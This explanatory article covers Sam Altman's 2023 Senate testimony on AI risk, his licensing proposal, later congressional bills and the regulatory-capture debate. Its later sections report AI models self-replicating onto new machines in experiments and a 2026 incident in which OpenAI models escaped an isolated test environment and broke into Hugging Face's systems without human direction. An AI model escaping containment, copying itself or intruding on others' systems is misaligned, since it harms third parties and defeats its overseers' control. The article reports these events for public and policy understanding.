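# Sam Altman's 2023 Senate warning that AI could "go quite wrong"

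## What Altman told the Senate and what he asked for

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 he testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He told the senators that his worst fear was of his industry doing the world serious harm, and he warned, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He asked for a government agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

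Altman and his co-founders set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, benefits all of humanity. By 2023 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it. The company released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next, which enables it to answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his written statement for the hearing, Altman (2023) wrote, "Six months ago, no one had heard of ChatGPT." OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

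GPT-4 prompted an open letter the same month. Its signatories, among them well-known executives and AI researchers, asked laboratories to stop work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months so that society could consider the risks. They also asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a passage quoted in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023). Gary Marcus, a signatory who sat next to Altman at the witness table, said about 27,000 people had signed by the time of the hearing.

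Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and had long criticised the unreliability of systems like ChatGPT. He wanted independent scientists to examine such systems before release and a Cabinet-level body to oversee them. The third witness was Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Her company wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

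Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law; Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording in which a clone of his voice read remarks that ChatGPT had written. Senators of both parties said they did not want Congress to repeat the mistakes it had made with social media when dealing with AI.

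### The exchange

Blumenthal, who asked the first questions, wanted to know whether independent laboratories should rate AI models for accuracy. Altman thought this was a great idea. Blumenthal then turned to employment. He read out an earlier sentence in which Altman had called the creation of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

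Altman answered the part of the question about jobs, but he said nothing about the existence of humanity and did not name a nightmare. He expected a significant effect on jobs that would be very difficult to predict, and thought the work people did afterward would be better than today's. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at "tasks, not jobs". He said it would entirely automate some jobs and create new ones, and that cushioning the change would be mostly up to government.

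Blumenthal asked the other two witnesses the same questions. Montgomery talked about training workers. Marcus disagreed with Altman about the long run. He said that AGI, which he thought was perhaps 50 years away, would replace a large fraction of human jobs. He also said he did not believe that Altman's worst fear was employment, adding, "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is." Blumenthal then asked Altman if he cared to respond.

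Altman first returned to jobs for a few sentences. He then said his worst fears were that "the field, the technology, the industry" would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many different ways and that the danger was why he and his colleagues had started the company. He then warned that AI could "go quite wrong" and said they wanted to be vocal about the danger and work with the government to prevent it.

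He gave no example, and nobody asked for one. Blumenthal thanked him and Hawley took over. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the same day, in *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated*, that Altman had "mostly avoided specifics". That is a fair description of this answer, but less so of the hearing as a whole.

Press versions of the warning also differ slightly from the official transcript. CBS News quoted Altman as ending with an appeal, "we have to be clear-eyed about it". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said "we try to be very clear-eyed about what the downside case is", a claim about what OpenAI already does. CBS also wrote that he feared significant harm "unless it is properly regulated", but Altman attached no such condition. He mentioned working with the government only afterwards, as something his company wanted.

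### The sentence from 2015

The line that Blumenthal read out is the opening of *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 post on Altman's blog, and it refers to literal human extinction, not job losses. Altman compared superhuman machine intelligence with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but much less likely to "destroy every human in the universe". He wrote that the machine would not need to be malevolent. He thought it more likely that it would not care about people and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to the way people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria ill.

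Altman wrote that it was difficult to have strong opinions about whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that the machine would be dangerous but dismiss it as impossible or certainly far off.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on the US government, and all others, to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. "We'd need a new agency to do this," he wrote. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past "a certain checkpoint", the government might require them to work only on computers cut off from any network, or to let third parties review parts of the code. He was not optimistic that such measures would stop anything except accidental errors, but thought them worth trying. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates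 the post to the first week of March 2015, when Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that backs young start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

The agency, the threshold and the outside review that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 were all at least eight years old. But at the hearing he didn't repeat the claim about extinction or correct Blumenthal's guess about jobs. In 2015 he had also doubted that "a little bit of regulation" would make American companies lose their lead. In 2023, when Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked what could go wrong with an agency, the first risk Altman named was losing ground to China.

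### The dangers he named

The hearing lasted almost three hours. Altman was more concrete in the rest of his testimony than in his answer about his worst fears, though he gave the details across replies to different senators.

Hawley raised elections first. He described research in which a language model predicted people's answers to opinion surveys, and asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern. He was worried about models' broader ability to manipulate and persuade people, and to supply disinformation one person at a time in conversation. With a national election due the following year, he was "nervous about it". But he expected people to adapt, as they had when they learned about Photoshop and came to distrust photographs, though he said this would be "like that, but on steroids".

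Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked which abilities should make a model dangerous enough to need a licence. Altman asked to reply later in writing. When pressed to answer on the spot, he gave the examples of a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and one that "could help create novel biological agents".

Altman made his most exotic proposal in answer to John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use the technology to kill everyone, and to say what rules they would make. Altman based his proposed tests on that assumption. One would check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning make working copies of itself and get a copy out of its developer's control. This was the closest he came that day to the subject of his 2015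 post.

Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, also asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman replied, "I think we shouldn't allow that." When Graham asked whether it could be done, Altman said, "Sure."

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to endorse the principles of transparency, accountability and limits on use. Altman agreed. He added that they had rightly spent most of the time on current risks, but that more capable systems were coming, "maybe not super far" off, and they also needed to discuss the challenges those systems would bring.

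### The licence proposal

In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability. He was firmer under questioning. Graham compared AI with nuclear power, which requires a licence from a regulator, and asked whether AI tools should need one too, from an agency that could revoke it. Altman said yes to each part.

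Altman gave Senator Kennedy the fullest version of his proposal. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and withdraw the licence from those who failed to comply. The standards would be specific tests for dangerous abilities, which a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results.

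Ossoff asked where to set the threshold for requiring a licence. Altman said the easiest approach would be to license any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount would have to change over time, and come down as researchers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. A regulator can apply a computing threshold before training begins, because developers know roughly how much computation they will need, but the rule would miss a model that gained a dangerous ability with less. A threshold based on abilities addresses what the public cares about, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists.

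Altman wanted lighter rules below the threshold. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify, could work under "a different framework". He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, because a large company could handle a regulatory burden that a small one could not. He did not want to exempt small developers entirely, because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model." People later disputed who would gain from such a threshold.

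Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a field. Altman replied that the abilities of existing models did not require a licence, and that he meant it for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. His proposal was therefore less of an immediate sacrifice than it sounded when he was agreeing with Graham.

Altman showed the same preference for tests over delay when Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months, as the open letter proposed. He said the letter framed the issue wrongly. OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within the next six months. He considered audits and safety standards that a model had to meet before training more important, and was not sure what anyone would do after a pause of fixed length. He did expect that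 developers would one day find something they did not understand and need to stop. Days later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing the creation of AI far beyond human ability would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

Altman's written testimony asked for less than he did at the hearing. It recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for development and release above a capability threshold, with incentives for compliance. Registration is much weaker than licensing, because a company that registers only has to inform the government, not wait for its consent. Altman also wanted testing inside and outside the company before release, publication of the results, standards regularly updated by a broad range of experts, and international cooperation. He did not mention a new agency, the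 withdrawal of a licence or a threshold of computing power in the written testimony. All three came up during the hearing, where Graham was the first to suggest revocation. The new agency, at least, was an old idea of Altman's, though he was probably also being agreeable to senators to some extent.

### The warning as a forecast

Altman's statement that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" is almost empty as a prediction. It is conditional, describes what can happen rather than what will, and gives no probability or date. He would be right if AI caused a catastrophe and still not mistaken if it caused none, because then the technology would not have gone wrong. He committed himself only to the view that some of the possible bad outcomes are very large.

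The dangers he named are easier to check, although he proposed testing for them and did not predict that they would occur. Some leave little trace, because no one files an incident report when a chatbot changes a voter's mind. Self-replication is the best documented. In an early round of tests, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks, covering steps such as obtaining resources and running a copy on new machines. They found no "credible threat of self-replication", though the models could do many of the steps and were improving fast.

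By May 2026, however, AI models had shown the ability to self-replicate that Altman wanted regulators to test for in 2023, at least under favourable conditions. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) described experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, in which a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. In separate trials it made a working copy of itself 33% of the time. However, the researchers had told the models to do this and had planted security flaws in the target machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* consulted outside experts, who thought it looked "less like rogue AI breaking loose" than like a preview of better hacking tools. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating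 without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reported that several stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, and that models small enough for cheap household devices might be months away from it.

The main evidence on whether a model would step outside its bounds without instructions comes from Altman's own company. In July 2026 he announced, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). During internal tests of hacking skill, OpenAI's models had escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the episode a "warning shot" and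 described "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face had also attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, before it knew whose it was.

The damage was limited. The models obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Still, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it "the most severe activity of this kind" that the company had found. None of these accounts describes a model copying itself out of its developer's control unprompted. Researchers have seen models copy themselves when asked to, and OpenAI has seen an unprompted break-out in which no copying occurred. These events fall well short of significant harm to the world, but they make the "if" in Altman's sentence look less hypothetical than it did in 2023.

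The incident also shows a weakness in the version of the proposal he gave Kennedy. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test required before deployment would never have applied to it. The licence described in Altman's written testimony might have applied, because it would cover development as well as release.

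## How senators and commentators read the warning

Most senators took Altman's warning at face value. They voiced doubts about Congress, federal agencies and technology companies in general, but rarely about him. They drew quite different conclusions from the warning, though, and few dwelt on the danger he had written about in 2015.

Richard Durbin of Illinois, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the hearing historic. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". To show the size of the task the witnesses were giving Congress, he repeated Altman's phrase, "things can go quite wrong", and Marcus's statement that AI threatened democracy. Durbin was not sure Congress could respond quickly or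 with enough expertise, so he asked which existing agency could.

### The lesson of social media

Senators were receptive largely because of what had happened with social media. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Durbin recalled that the thinking at the time was to give a new industry some breathing space and see what happened. He was unhappy with the outcome, citing child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. The week before, his committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue he said had waited almost two decades for attention.

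Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media". Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, thought the consequences of generative AI would exceed those of social media "by orders of magnitude", so Congress must not act as late again. Graham gave the example of a mother who complains three times to an app company that other users are bullying her child, gets no reply, and cannot sue after the child's suicide.

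Senators who already believed they had acted too late on social media took a chief executive's request for early rules as confirmation, and exactly what he feared mattered little. The comparison with social media also steered their questions toward harms they knew. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, said her office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Altman objected that "this is not social media", because a ChatGPT user is alone with the tool and a falsehood spreads only once someone posts it elsewhere. The distinction is fair, but Graham and Coons returned to social media in the next two rounds of questions.

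### An agency, and doubts about agencies

Graham reached the firmest conclusion. He saw three time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. He wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" to issue his proposed nuclear-style licence, and he thought such an agency should be easy to create. He argued that companies would behave better if they "could actually be taken out of business".

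Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency." He cited as precedents the commissions Congress set up when railroads were hurting farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. He had introduced a bill for a digital commission in the House the year before and planned to reintroduce it. But his agency would deal with social media as well as AI, and he worried most about disinformation. His proposal was very different from the licence for systems approaching AGI that Altman had described to Hirono.

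Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, agreed that Congress had to do something, and pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars. He was more worried about who would own the technology. He found it "really terrifying to see how few companies now control" people's lives, and noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed its rival Anthropic. Altman conceded that only a few companies could afford to train frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and said they needed "incredible scrutiny", but he saw some benefit in the government having fewer companies to watch. He thought the technology was spreading power anyway, through the many businesses that built products on OpenAI's models. Booker was unconvinced, having heard similar promises about earlier technologies, but he called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and found his values compelling.

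Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, was the most careful of the senators. He said he sensed a willingness to take part that was "genuine and authentic", but added in the same closing remarks that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and turn out to dislike every rule. He had also warned that companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies unless Congress gave the agencies money and scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures of government regulation for every success. Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent and preferred to let people sue.

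Blumenthal could believe the witnesses and still doubt that their goodwill would protect anyone. His remark about rules also suggests that it is better to judge the warning by whether OpenAI supported particular rules once legislators had written them than by an impression of Altman's character.

IBM was the only company testifying that opposed a new agency. When Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be one, she said, "I don't think so." She accepted that some AI tools might need a licence, but she argued for regulating uses instead, on the grounds that harm occurs where the technology meets people. She said that a bank that relies on AI and discriminates in granting credit is already responsible, and that existing regulators could act now, while Congress might take a long time to create a new agency. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would outlaw some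 uses and regulate others by risk. When Coons pressed her, she agreed that the existing regulators lacked resources and powers, and she told Booker she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

Hirono had a good objection to IBM's proposal to regulate AI by use. The same tool can write a joke or election disinformation, so a regulator cannot sort general-purpose models by use in advance. Rules on use would also have been hard to apply to the models that broke out of OpenAI's internal tests in 2026, because nobody had yet used them outside the company.

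### The press and the critics

The Philadelphia Inquirer carried an Associated Press report that described the senators' questioning as polite, in contrast to the grillings that social media executives had received. The report attributed this partly to members of both parties wanting Altman's expertise. Altman had also dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, and several of them told CNBC that they were impressed. The Inquirer's headline was about his call for a regulator, and the warning appeared well down the story, with the observation that he had mostly avoided specifics. Other outlets built headlines on the quotation itself, which is short, ominous and needs no context, but those headlines did not explain what Altman feared.

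Researchers who study the harms AI already causes were less impressed than the senators. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, saw "such an irony" in hearing concerns about harm from people who were rapidly releasing the systems responsible for it. She noted that Altman had shown no sign of slowing ChatGPT's development. She also thought his proposals did not go far enough, and wanted limits on AI in policing and on the use of biometric data, such as face scans.

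Altman had told Coons that releasing systems early gives people and institutions the time they need to get used to the technology while it is still weak, and that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. This is a serious answer to the charge of irony, but also a convenient one for a company with a product to sell. He had no comparable answer to the complaint about his proposals. He said the licence was not meant for existing models, so it would not have affected a police force already using face recognition. On this point West's demands were closer to IBM's position than to Altman's.

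Some critics go further and argue that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, both at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in any case.

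Sympathy for the doomsayers probably does not explain the result. According to the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes dismissed the catastrophic scenarios as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, at least for the short-term effect of reading headlines. But they can't show much about legislators, who have limited time and staff for hearings and votes. A senator could remain just as concerned about biased software and still spend a year on a bill about superintelligence.

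The hearing gives little support to the claim that Altman's warning distracted senators from present harms. Right after the warning, Hawley asked about elections. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said ChatGPT had written her a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, and asked how OpenAI would pay artists. Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, asked about languages other than English, and Ossoff asked about children. Blumenthal and Hawley's later bill fits the claim better.

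### What Congress did next

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), a bulletin from Blumenthal's office, mentioned Altman first among the witnesses who had testified beforehand. The framework called for an independent oversight body, licences for developers and legal liability for harms. It was stricter than Altman's proposal in at least one way. Its text, archived in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would have to register, whereas Altman had said that existing models did not need a licence.

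Blumenthal told a hearing on 12 September, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," and said he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. His office published the remarks as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He also recalled asking Altman what his greatest fear was, but he repeated only his own nightmare of mass unemployment and not Altman's answer.

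No licensing law followed. On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

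The tests would not amount to a licence, because developers would have to submit to them but not pass them, and the bill gives the department no power to refuse a release because of the results. Licensing appears only among the measures that the energy secretary would have to consider in a plan for Congress, due within 360 days. The secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. That process could be slow, and Altman had told Ossoff that the threshold would need to change as methods improved.

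The bill covers threats to civil liberties and jobs, but most of it is about losing control of AI. It defines "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives the people in charge of it, and calls for an assessment of "existential threats to humanity". In 2023 Blumenthal had suggested that Altman's line about the existence of humanity might refer to jobs. Two years later he sponsored this bill, which mostly addresses the danger Altman had meant. The change could be the distraction that critics feared or a reasonable response to more capable systems, and the bill's text doesn't show which.

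The two senators were still asking for a vote in September 2026. In a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they wrote that break-ins by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that his chamber would not act before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Trump was also suspicious of the industry's motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them; Durbin had marvelled at much the same thing in 2023 but taken it as a reason to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed.

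As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a licence for an AI model. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office published in August, described the government's review of frontier models before release as voluntary and said a rigorous process "requires a statutory framework". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals on 4 December, all pending. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman requested, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, summarises the original version of the House FRONTIER Act, which would license the outside organisations that check developers, not the models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators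 inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

Meanwhile, something like a licence has emerged without a vote in Congress. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the Trump administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that this had made government approval a formal part of releasing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues thought Schiff's bill would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Until Congress passes such a bill, a president can change the practice or drop it.

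## The argument that the warning served OpenAI's interests

Companies sometimes ask for rules that would restrain them, and economists explain that such rules may hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. Critics applied this explanation to Altman on the day he testified. They said that requiring a licence for powerful AI would protect OpenAI from competitors, and that he was using the danger to win support for the requirement. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which firms come to shape or control, for their own benefit, the regulation that should restrain them.

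### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify the article with the idea.

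Stigler began with the state's power to coerce. He thought an industry with political influence would rather have the government control who may enter than give it a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the government to hold back substitutes, as butter producers would like to suppress margarine.

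Stigler tested the theory on the limits that every US state placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore competed less, and where the roads were better. He inferred influence from the pattern of the rules rather than from the arguments made for them. Nobody can run such a test on an American AI licence, because Congress has not created one.

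The theory is also weakest at explaining why regulation starts, which is the question that matters most here. An essay in ProMarket (2021) objected that industries oppose new rules too often for Stigler's claim to hold at that stage. Another ProMarket essay praises Stigler's article but says its most famous line claims too much.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the competition. The moral case gives politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised that some industry representatives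 feared he would get rid of costly ones. He also thought regulators liked simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has applied both theories to AI. People who warn about the dangers of AI are the Baptists, and established developers are the bootleggers. Warnings of danger persuade lawmakers to impose a rule such as a licence, which brings fixed costs for testing, audits and lawyers. Those costs weigh most on small firms, some of which give up or never start, and the remaining companies can charge more or take a larger share of the market. R Street considers many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and says the alliance need not be cynical, since people inside an industry can share the advocates' fears. Altman could therefore have believed his warning while also standing to gain from the regulation it encouraged.

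### What a licence might cost

Suppose a licence cost every developer $10 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, but 50% for one that takes in $20 million, which would probably put the smaller company out of business. The larger company would come out ahead if the licence kept away rivals that would have reduced its profit by more than $10 million a year.

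Under a threshold like the one Altman proposed, the small company would pay nothing unless it tried to build a frontier model. The first year's licence would then add 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, or 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. The fee matters less as frontier models become more expensive to train, and an investor willing to pay for the training run is unlikely to withdraw because of the licence.

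Delay could cost a newcomer more than the fee. If the agency takes a year to decide, and the newcomer spends $5 million a month on staff and idle computers, waiting costs $60 million. An established company might wait just as long for permission to release its next model, but it can sell its existing ones in the meantime. The agency could also refuse. In Stigler's example, the board kept new airlines out, whatever they were willing to pay. The agency's discretion is therefore a more convincing reason to worry about a licence than the cost of compliance.

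The exemption is also less generous to competitors than it looks. Many of the start-ups that Altman wanted to spare are OpenAI's customers, because they build their products on its models. OpenAI has most reason to fear a company that is about to cross the threshold and so lose the exemption. Open-source developers have a further problem, because if they lose a licence they cannot withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off.

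### Capture at the hearing

The witnesses raised the problem themselves. When Welch asked what perils an agency might bring, Altman said one was a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and that regulation had clearly had this effect before. Marcus then added, "The other obvious peril is regulatory capture." He described rules that, like greenwashing, make Congress appear to act but accomplish nothing except keeping out small companies through the burden they impose. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript attributes the phrase "regulatory capture" to Marcus, though some press accounts credit Altman.

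Altman's remark counts slightly in his favour, since he told Congress to avoid the outcome that critics accuse him of seeking, but he gave up nothing by making it. Blumenthal took the risk seriously enough to return to it after Welch had finished, warning that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and shut out competitors.

Hawley went further, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the country's history for 100 years. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a federal private right of action, a law that would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company, alone or in a class action. People given false medical or election information, for example, could present their evidence to a judge.

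Altman seemed puzzled. He asked Hawley to forgive his ignorance and said, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley replied that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that he did not think any federal law guaranteed that people harmed by generative AI could sue. Altman thought other laws already covered harm from technology, but said that if the question was whether clearer laws on AI and consumer protection would be good, his answer was "definitely yes". He had agreed to Graham's licence at once, but he did not commit to Hawley's proposal in the same way.

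Marcus was more critical, saying the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and that litigation could take a decade or more. When Hawley asked if he really thought litigation would be slower than Congress, Marcus said yes, in some ways. He also pointed to gaps in the law. A court can consider one false statement, but he was not sure which law would apply if someone used AI to produce billions of them. He did not oppose lawsuits but did not want to depend on them. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion.

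Lawsuits would partly address the problem of regulatory capture. An industry would find it harder to win over judges and juries across the country than a single agency, and a right to sue gives no one the power to deny new companies permission to compete. But someone usually has to suffer harm before a court can award damages. That may work for bad medical advice, where there is a patient and a record of what the chatbot said, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone make a new biological agent.

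### Who made the charge

The same day, Rowe (2023) reported in Tech.co's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony* that critics saw the proposal as a ploy to stop rivals from growing strong enough to displace OpenAI. Rowe compared this to pulling up a ladder behind oneself. Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert, made a different complaint, writing that Altman was asking for a new agency so that he would have "lots of time" to act as though no existing rules covered AI companies.

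Altman's critics were therefore accusing him of two nearly opposite things. A licence could keep out OpenAI's rivals only if Congress created it, whereas on Renieris's account OpenAI would benefit most if Congress spent years discussing an agency while existing regulators held back. Her complaint fits later events better, as no federal licensing law has followed. However, that is mostly due to Congress and two administrations, and is weak evidence of what Altman intended in 2023.

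Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro made a fuller version of the ladder argument in 2024 on Econlib, an economics website. Crombie was a start-up founder who had worked on AI products at Microsoft, and Nicastro was a research intern at the libertarian Cato Institute. They argued that OpenAI could protect its profits either through costly innovation or by getting the government to reduce the number of new competitors. They translated Altman's request for licences, safety rules and tests as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry."

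Crombie and Nicastro also quoted "go quite wrong" as an example of Altman's vagueness, and said he should have stated any specific concerns plainly. This is a fair criticism of that answer, but he had named several specific dangers to other senators that morning. They also claimed that the cost of capital makes it difficult to enter the market and that regulatory capture makes it "virtually impossible". A fee would not keep out a company that could afford to build a frontier model. An agency might keep one out by refusing or stalling its application, but they did not explain why the agency Altman proposed would do so.

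Investors and supporters of open-source AI also made the accusation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites statements by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as examples of charges of regulatory capture that seem to serve the accuser's own interests. All three had commercial reasons to dislike a licence, because Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, Hugging Face hosts open models and Meta had released models for others to build on. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz also announced that it would give money to political candidates who shared its views on technology. A commercial interest doesn't refute either the accusation against OpenAI or Altman's warning.

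### How well the argument holds up

The claim that the warning helped OpenAI can be true whether or not AI could cause great harm, because the claim is only about what the company stood to gain. Someone who sells smoke alarms also gains from talk about fires, and fires are a real danger.

People who had nothing to gain from OpenAI's success were also afraid. Marcus told the senators that he had largely stopped writing about technical questions in February 2023 to work on policy. He changed his mind when Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney on the market after it had, among other things, advised a journalist to get a divorce. "This is frightening," he recalled thinking. He worried more about unreliable systems and misinformation than about superhuman machines. The signatories of the open letter were closer to Altman's older fear of such machines, and they wanted to hold OpenAI back. Altman had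 called for an agency in 2015, before he had an AI company to protect. It is therefore very unlikely that he invented the danger as a sales pitch, though by 2023 he may have found it convenient to believe.

Marcus told the subcommittee that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting beside him. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was doing the job because he loved it. These are reasons to doubt that he was simply after money, but they do not settle whether the warning served OpenAI's interests. Yandle's theory allows for sincere advocates, and a company can benefit from a rule even if its chief executive owns none of its shares.

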